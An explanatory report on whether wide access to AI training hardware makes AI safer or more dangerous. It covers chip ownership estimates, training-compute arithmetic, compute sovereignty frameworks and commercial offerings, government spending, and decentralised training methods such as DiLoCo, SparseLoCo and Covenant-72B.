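# Compute Sovereignty and AI Risk: Does Wide Access to Training Hardware Make AI Safer or More Dangerous?

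## Training hardware and who owns it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable models, called frontier models, need so much of it that only a few companies can afford to train one. Some researchers think the world would be safer if more people could train powerful AI, because they see danger in leaving the technology to a handful of firms and governments. Others disagree, because each new developer could turn out to be malicious or careless. The effect on safety depends largely on who gets the hardware, how much they get and on what conditions. It therefore also depends on compute sovereignty, which is the control that a state, institution or group has over the compute it relies on.

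Three dangers are at issue. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Power concentration means that a few people or institutions gain decisive economic, political or military power.

### Chips and clusters

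An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, with thousands of operations running at once. The best-known chips come from Nvidia, while Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium lines. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the hardware, money and data behind AI. At full load, one such chip needs roughly 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan.

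Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak rate comes from the chip's specification sheet, and real performance can fall well short of it.

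No single chip could train a frontier model in a lifetime. Developers use clusters, which are groups of chips joined by fast links so they can work on one job, and house them in data centres that supply power and cooling. The largest data centre by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 1.5 million. The company has been expanding the site, which may explain the difference.

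### What each stage of a model's life needs

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the cluster feeds the model text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. The chips divide the work but have to combine their results at every step, many thousands of times over, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Memory is the other constraint. A standard set-up stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which cover the parameter itself, its pending correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For a model of 70 billion parameters, that is about 1.1 terabytes, the entire memory of fourteen H100s, and processing the text takes more.

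Post-training makes the raw predictor useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating these attempts, which separate groups of chips can do while exchanging data only occasionally.

Inference, which means running a finished model, needs the least hardware per copy. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. A company with a billion users still needs an enormous number of chips for inference, but they can be in many places because the copies don't need to communicate with each other. Pre-training is much harder to spread across locations, which is the main obstacle to pooling many owners' hardware over the internet.

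### How much compute a training run takes

The usual unit for a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single multiplication or addition. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4. So a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs

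6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is within reach of a great many organisations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate the run takes about 42,000 chip-hours, so 64 chips would finish in under a month. In its ownership estimates Epoch AI assumes a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, which makes the bill roughly $83,000. (Failed attempts, staff and data come on top.)

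Many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters, and for these models the rule should count only the active parameters. The rule also leaves out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which is a growing share of the total.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 8,000 times the example above. By the same arithmetic, that run would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months and cost about $700 million in rent. Some 2026 models are probably larger, but outsiders have to estimate their training compute. Developers often do not disclose it, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP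 for an Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5".

The long-run direction is clearer than any single figure. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. More chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33 per cent and better chips for 27 per cent, according to an Epoch analysis that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Not every new model has been bigger. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models was about a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025, as the news site Transformer recounted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

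A training run of any fixed size keeps getting cheaper, because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A newcomer can therefore become able to train a model that would have led the field two years earlier and still fall further behind the leaders in raw compute.

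Developers also pay for more than the final training run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI drew on for *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Someone who can afford one run of a given size may not be able to afford the research needed to learn how to do it well.

### Who owns the chips

Most of the hardware belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together had just over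 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

The shares differ somewhat when compute is counted by location. In an October 2026 entry, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that customs records and production data suggest 72 per cent of the AI compute made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

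Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so these ownership figures are all inferred from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates total sales, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and typical prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them. For Nvidia's chips, it uses estimates of how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from each large buyer. Analysts at Bloomberg, for example, put Microsoft's share at 19 per cent. About 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from data-centre products, and Microsoft presumably buys few gaming cards, so it accounts for about 21 per cent of data-centre revenue. Epoch checks such figures against the companies' capital spending and Nvidia's own statements about its largest customers. It also raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent, because big buyers get discounts and so receive more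 chips for their money.

The results are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals in which the upper bound is mostly about twice the lower, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It omits smaller makers' chips and the gaming graphics cards in private homes, which matter to anyone who hopes to pool them. It also omits some hyperscaler hardware, such as the chips that Meta designs for itself in fairly small numbers, so some omissions raise the 71 per cent figure and others lower it.

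Smuggled chips are a bigger gap in the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Even at the high end of the range, China would have far less compute than the hyperscalers.

Nobody has fully listed the owners of about a quarter of Nvidia's chips, measured by computing power. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably hold most of them. Some belong to national projects outside the United States, a category that brought Nvidia 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. New sales may also be spreading out a little. For most of 2025, the four big cloud companies alone made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, while in the quarter to January 2026 all five hyperscalers together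 made up slightly over half. However, this evidence covers only a single quarter, and the trend over two years was towards concentration.

### Who uses them

The most prominent AI developers own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, but share them with advertising systems and, in Google's case, with cloud customers. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover research, training and inference together.

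| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main source of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rented |
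| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that their order could easily be reversed. OpenAI's figure is the most certain of the large ones because the company has disclosed that the electrical power of its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Combined with faster chips, that growth implies about 17 times as much compute.

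The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's stock depends on how much hardware was running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used a little under 40 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to roughly half. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology, smaller developers, and open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

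At the end of 2025 there was a good deal of capable hardware that the leading developers were not using. That may change, because OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world total between them. If their compute quadruples every year while that total triples, they double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 per cent within five. Long contracts that already tie up much of the capacity could slow them down, and so could the price of compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

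The stock has grown since those totals were compiled. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year, and Google's TPUs alone added about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

Renting hardware gives its owner power over the user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceXAI, which trains competing models. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

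## What compute sovereignty means for states, institutions and groups

A country can depend on someone else's hardware, much as Anthropic depends on SpaceXAI's. Its hospitals and universities may run AI on machines located abroad, or on local machines owned by a foreign company. Politicians call the remedy compute sovereignty, but they use the phrase for projects as different as a data centre, a chip factory and a contract with Microsoft.

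### Location, ownership and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the idea into three questions about a country. How much AI compute stands on its territory? What nationality are the companies that own the data centres? And what nationality are the vendors whose chips fill them? To find answers, they surveyed nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. (A public cloud is a commercial service that rents computers to any paying customer.)

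A country's standing depends heavily on whether one asks where the chips are, who owns them or who supplies them. The survey found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres, and 132 of them had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions are in 33 countries. In 24 of these countries the chips are good enough for training, and in the other nine they are suited only to running finished models. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to the news outlet GZERO Media. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI compute within their borders that belongs to a domestic provider. If the chips must also come from a domestic supplier, only the United States and China qualify, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

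Even a count of two may be too high. The third question covers only the company that sells the chip, and Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. But the survey also leaves out small local cloud companies and the clusters that firms build for their own use, so it understates some countries' domestic compute.

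Which of the three questions matters depends on what the government wants, and Hawkins and colleagues do not suggest that every country should progress from one to the next. Each answer also has drawbacks. Attracting data centres, for instance, makes supply more secure but uses up electricity, water and land.

The levels also give a government different powers. A state with a data centre on its soil can inspect, regulate or close it, whoever owns it, and so can stop a training run there. The power to keep a run going is harder to get, because it also requires an operator that will not pull out and a vendor that will go on selling chips. People who want sovereignty in order to regulate AI mostly need the power to stop runs, while those who fear a foreign cut-off need the power to continue them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which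 concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see, control and run the machines, networks and power supply.

### Compute North, South and Desert

The 2024 paper sorted countries by location alone. Its authors went through the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023 and recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each of 187 cloud regions. They then put countries into one of three groups:

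- **Compute North:** 17 countries with chips suited to training, at that time the A100 or the newer H100. Apart from India and China, nearly all are rich. They could, for example, require an audit before a training run starts on their soil.
- **Compute South:** 13 countries whose best chip was the V100 of 2017, adequate for running models but slow for training them. These countries can influence which systems companies deploy locally but have little say in how developers build them.
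- **Compute Desert:** every other country in the world, none of which had any AI chips from these providers.

Eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, the newest chip, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 to 22, but they mostly had V100s because American export controls had cut off its access to better chips.

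These labels can mislead because the census recorded whether a region had a type of chip but not how many, and it left out Google's TPUs and everything outside the public cloud. Finland was in the Desert because it had no AI chips from the six providers, yet the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD graphics chips. The United Arab Emirates was also in the Desert and has since become one of the biggest spenders on AI hardware. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now automates a similar count and classes the V100 as good for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on extra examples) and for running models. It still rates each location by its best chip, so a site with a few H100s ranks as high as one with 100,000.

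A country's group also does not determine what its developers can do. Drawing on interviews with ten experts from policy, research and the cloud industry, Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that developers elsewhere could usually send training jobs to American data centres without losing much performance, which would help explain why the hardware has stayed there. A start-up in Nairobi can train a model in Virginia if it can pay, though it will be subject to American law and the provider's terms.

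### Six kinds of access

Access to hardware is therefore a separate question from where the hardware is located. There are at least six kinds of access, which differ in how easily someone can revoke them and how much of the user's work others can see.

| Kind of access | Who can cut it off | Who can see the training | Scale of training it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model, by sending requests to the developer's machines | The developer, its cloud provider and the governments over them | The developer, which receives the requests and any custom training data | None, or light fine-tuning through the developer's service |
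| Downloading weights, meaning a model's parameters | Nobody, once the copy exists; the developer can only withhold later versions | Nobody, except perhaps the owner of the hardware that the user runs it on | Fine-tuning, often on a few chips; anything larger needs more hardware |
| Renting compute | The provider, its home government and the government where the machines stand | The provider knows the customer, the number of chips and the hours, but often not the data or the model | From one chip to the frontier, for those who can pay |
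| Sharing a public machine | The public body that allocates computing time | That body, which reads the applications and can monitor the jobs | Around 10^24 FLOP for a favoured project on a very large machine; far less for most users |
| Owning a national cluster | The government, and any foreign company that operates it; chip suppliers can refuse replacements | The owner and the operator; outsiders see little beyond the building and its power use | Around 10^25 FLOP in a few months with several thousand recent chips |
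| Pooling private hardware over the internet | Possibly no single party; each owner can withdraw only their own chips | It depends on the design, and perhaps nobody sees the whole run | Far below the frontier so far |

Access to a hosted model is the easiest kind to lose. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* cites the abrupt shut-off of Anthropic's Mythos model as a case of users abroad losing access at a foreign government's whim. Downloaded weights and pooled hardware are the hardest to take away, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to monitor. A shared public machine is a partial exception to this tradeoff, because its operator can see who is training what, and a researcher in the country that owns it is less at risk of being cut off by a foreign company than a cloud customer is.

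Two national projects give an idea of scale. South Korea's A.X K1, a government-backed model from a group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, the group trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips with some 10 trillion tokens of text. If the model went through the text once, the usual rule gives

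6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about one 250th of the compute behind Grok 4. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Assuming that each is a little over twice as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 per cent of its peak, 100 days of training would come to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, still only a sixteenth of Grok 4. Neither country could compete at the frontier with these machines, though both could train models that would have been among the best in the world a few years earlier.

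Training hardware in one country can also give people elsewhere access to models. SK Telecom published A.X K1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, including people who could never have trained the model.

Supporters of wide access often call it "democratisation". *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, found that people use the word for four separate aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how AI is governed. A hosted model serves the first aim but does little for the others. Rented chips help with development, but the rent goes to a hyperscaler. None of the six kinds of access gives the public a say in how AI is governed. The aims can also conflict, because a public that did have a say might choose to restrict access, for example by forbidding the release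 of a dangerous model's weights.

### Hard cases

A national data centre that an American cloud company runs on Nvidia chips meets the test of location but fails the other two. This arrangement seems to be common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public records to study 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American-operated share of value was 56 per cent. Confirmed domestic operators had 11 per cent of the total value. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips used American designs.

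When an American company operates a data centre abroad, the US government gains some legal power over it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever the servers are, and Richardson and colleagues think that governments could use operators in the same way to enforce rules on AI. They add the 54 per cent of world capacity located in the United States to the 48 per cent of the rest with American operators, which puts about 76 per cent of the world's compute within possible American jurisdiction. This figure is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing power, data on China are limited, data collection ended in 2024, and 36 per cent of the value had no known operator. A claim to jurisdiction is also weaker than control, since the host government has its own claim and local police to enforce it. Still, a host country that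 relies on an American operator clearly has less independence than the data centre's location suggests.

Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, is publicly owned and serves hundreds of research projects. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a European consortium called EUROPA used it in training experiments with a model of 951.9 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active per token. JUPITER is designed for general science, and the links between its computers are 36 times slower than the link between each graphics chip and its companion processor. The team reorganised the work so that the chips spent less time waiting, and raised the speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip.

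That is impressive engineering, but it only shows how fast training could run, and the model is not yet finished. One copy of the model takes up 384 chips and would process about 500,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take nearly eight months, so a full run would need several copies working in parallel on a machine that many others are waiting to use. The consortium has a strong claim to that time because it is one of the winners of an EU competition for an open model of at least 400 billion parameters covering all 24 official languages. JUPITER passes on location and ownership but fails on chips, because they are made by Nvidia. At present, no European machine of that size could pass on chips.

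An autocrat's national cluster is an even harder case, because it could satisfy all three questions and still make things worse. It would spread compute to one more state, but it may concentrate power within that state by giving the ruler a tool for surveillance or censorship that no court or opposition party can check. The UAE makes this a realistic concern. The democracy watchdog Freedom House rates it "not free", and it is one of the two largest investors in the CNAS index. OpenAI chose it as the first major foreign partner in its data-centre programme and argued that such partnerships can help governments become more liberal.

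The three questions do not capture this difference because they treat each country as a single unit. The meaning of sovereignty has also changed over time. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) note in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that it belonged to the monarch in the absolutist states of the sixteenth century, and that the revolutions of the eighteenth claimed it for the people. The problem also arises in democracies such as the United States, which passes every test even though a few companies own most of its AI compute.

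Groups inside a state can also claim sovereignty, sometimes against that state. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights of ownership, control, access and possession over data about their peoples. Similar questions apply to the compute a university or language community uses, including where the hardware is, who can switch it off and who decides how it is used. A university department that rents plenty of compute from Amazon has little sovereignty over it. Running its own small cluster would give the department more sovereignty, but perhaps too little compute to do much.

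### Sovereignty for sale

Companies now sell sovereignty as a product. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer to governments. They concluded that these products increase local control but often change the form of a country's dependence on the sellers without ending it.

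"Sovereign" clouds differ most in who runs them. In the weakest version, the American provider still owns and operates everything, and the customer gets software safeguards, such as encryption keys that Microsoft does not hold. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive one. In a stronger version, a local company runs the American provider's technology. In France, the defence group Thales controls S3NS, which runs on Google's cloud, with the aim of putting the data beyond the reach of American law. The most isolated clouds have no connection to the provider's worldwide network and sometimes none to the internet. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use them, though some analysts doubt that they have no remote "kill switches".

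Nvidia sells complete "AI factories", often through national telephone companies, and the Stanford researchers found them in 25 countries. Buyers own the hardware, but switching to another chipmaker could mean rewriting a great deal of software. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way by June 2026. Its partners can adapt the models to local languages but cannot inspect or change the underlying system. OpenAI also shelved its British data-centre project unilaterally. Smaller firms outside the United States have similar dependencies; Sovereign Australia AI, for example, relies on Nvidia's chips.

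Stanford's institute takes money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author is a consultant to Google. The main finding goes against those companies' marketing, so the funding is unlikely to explain it. Readers might be warier of the advice that governments should accept some dependence on American providers, because it suits the funders. Brookings (2026), another American think tank, gives much the same advice under the name "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, then diversifies suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching easier.

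Yew and colleagues worry more about who gets to define the term. They compare the sellers to the American and British oil companies that held concessions in the Middle East in the last century, when a state could be formally sovereign while a foreign firm controlled its main resource. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil was already in the ground, whereas the chips come from the seller. Some governments are trying to define the term by law. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* explains that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive uses.

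### How much governments are spending

By June 2026 CNAS had counted 185 government-backed projects that tie public money for AI hardware, models or data to national interests. About 59 per cent involve infrastructure, and governments announced more of these in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

The money is much less evenly spread than the announcements. Ten countries account for roughly 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion. Spain is putting $97 million into a supercomputing centre for health research, and France paid about $26 million for an extension with 112 AMD chips. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared hardware, which it hopes will serve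 300 researchers at five or more African institutions by its third year. All these sums need to be treated with caution because CNAS counts everything from early plans to money already spent.

More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the graphics chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, which could mean more local technology or less disclosure.

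Full independence would cost far more. The Center for European Policy Analysis, cited by GZERO Media, estimates that European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI would cost close to $600 billion over ten years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure at about two-thirds of the average yearly rate that estimate implies.

Costs like these give countries a reason to work together. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a "third way" and invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment. He proposes that governments share large machines, which is different from linking thousands of privately owned chips over the internet. Pooling would probably give each member more compute than it could afford alone, but the members would have to agree on who may train what, and democracies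 would be sharing that decision with Gulf monarchies. Unless they found another supplier, they would also still buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

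## Training on pooled hardware: how it works and how far it reaches

Developers can take pooling further than sharing large machines by spreading a single training run over hardware in many places. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), they can do this in two ways, which policy debates often confuse.

In multi-site training, one company divides a run among several data centres and coordinates them all. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Companies do it mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and may need 5 gigawatts by 2030, which is hard to get at a single site. In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their hardware over the internet, usually because none of them could afford the run alone.

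Multi-site training leaves the same few companies in charge, so it does little to widen access. Decentralised training could do more, but projects described that way often keep some central control. A strictly decentralised run has no central coordinator, and no project had fully achieved that when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Some projects use one server to combine everyone's results. In others, an organisation assigns work to each machine and monitors whether it gets done.

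### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give every node a full copy of the model. A node is whatever one participant connects, from a single computer to a small cluster. Each node processes different text and calculates a gradient, a list with one suggested correction for every parameter. After every step, the nodes average their gradients and all apply the result, so their copies stay identical.

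Inside a data centre the exchange is quick, because the links between computers carry tens of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took 14.8 trillion tokens to train:

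14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

The 2 is there because each node both sends and receives corrections. The exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. If the nodes had to finish each exchange within ten minutes, the largest model they could train this way would have about 600 million parameters.

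### Exchanging less often

The first remedy is to let nodes work alone for longer. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, does this in rounds:

1. Every node starts the round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, called H, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find out how far its copy has moved.
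4. The nodes average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, adding some momentum, which means that the model keeps moving in directions that recent rounds have favoured. The next round starts from the result.

With H at 500, the nodes communicate once every 500 steps instead of after every step, and the DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of performance. However, the nodes' copies of the model drift apart while they work alone, so averaging them doesn't produce the same model as ordinary training would.

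### Sending less each time

DiLoCo still sends one number for every parameter. SparseLoCo, from Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, sends only the largest changes, rounds them heavily and saves the remainder for later. If θ stands for the shared model's parameters at the start of a round, the update is

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

s_r = Q(Top-k(β × e_r + Δ_r))

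e_r ← β × e_r + Δ_r − s_r

θ ← θ − α × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_R) / R

where the arrow means "replace the left side with the right side" and

- r is the number of a node, and R is how many nodes there are;
- θ_r is node r's copy after H steps alone, so Δ_r is the movement of that copy with its sign reversed (which is why the last line subtracts);
- e_r is the error feedback, a store of everything that node r has calculated but not yet sent, which starts at zero;
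- β is a number slightly below 1 that makes old leftovers fade;
- Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of parameters, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero;
- Q rounds each surviving entry to one of a few values;
- s_r is the message that node r sends;
- α sets how far the shared model moves, and is often 1.

Suppose a node can send only one entry out of three, β is 0.95, and each round of training produces the changes 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1. In the first round it sends 0.9 and stores 0.5 and −0.1. In the second round the totals are 0.9, 0.975 and −0.195, so it sends the second entry. Without the stored values, it would send the first entry every round, and the second parameter would never change.

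When Sarfi and colleagues simply added Top-k to DiLoCo, the results were much worse, apparently because DiLoCo's momentum kept amplifying the few large entries that were sent. SparseLoCo drops the shared momentum, and the error feedback store does a similar job within each node.

In its biggest use so far, SparseLoCo compressed the data it sent 146-fold. It kept 64 of every 4,096 entries and used 2 bits for each entry's value and 12 for its position, so each block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every entry at 32 bits. Setting H to 30 would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch's example to about 170, and the compression would cut that to a little over one year.

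### The cost of adding nodes

The model gets worse as more nodes join, because more copies can drift apart. Sarfi and colleagues measured this by training a 512-million-parameter model on nodes that exchanged updates every 50 steps. The table gives the final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and small differences matter because removing them takes a lot of extra training.

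| Method | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, best setting for each column | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% of entries | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

With its best settings, SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo, but those settings send 6 to 25 per cent of the entries. It does worse than DiLoCo when it sends only 64 in every 4,096 entries (bottom row), the setting that gives the 146-fold compression. More frequent exchanges would probably narrow the gap, since the best share to send was lower when nodes exchanged more often.

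The penalty also shrinks as models grow. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training at several model sizes. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. With two nodes, DiLoCo's loss at 2.4 billion parameters was slightly lower than ordinary training's.

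Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing about a third of the training compute, so a run needs 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. This is a rough guess, since Charles and colleagues tested at most eight nodes and Sarfi and colleagues at most 32. The estimate would be too high if the penalty shrinks with model size, but nobody knows whether averaging works as well across thousands of copies. The safer option is to use a few powerful nodes, as the largest decentralised run did.

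### Covenant-72B

In March 2026 a company called Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that it had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the run. By the usual rule, it took

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. The best-known earlier run, INTELLECT-1 by the start-up Prime Intellect, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 2024 to train a model of 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s. In a July 2026 revision of their paper, Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest deployment of its kind.

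INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, whereas anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join Covenant-72B. The B200 is data-centre equipment, so this requirement ruled out nearly all private individuals. Each round had up to 20 participants and an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point. Twenty participants with eight chips each make 160 chips, or roughly 360 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 3,000 times as many.

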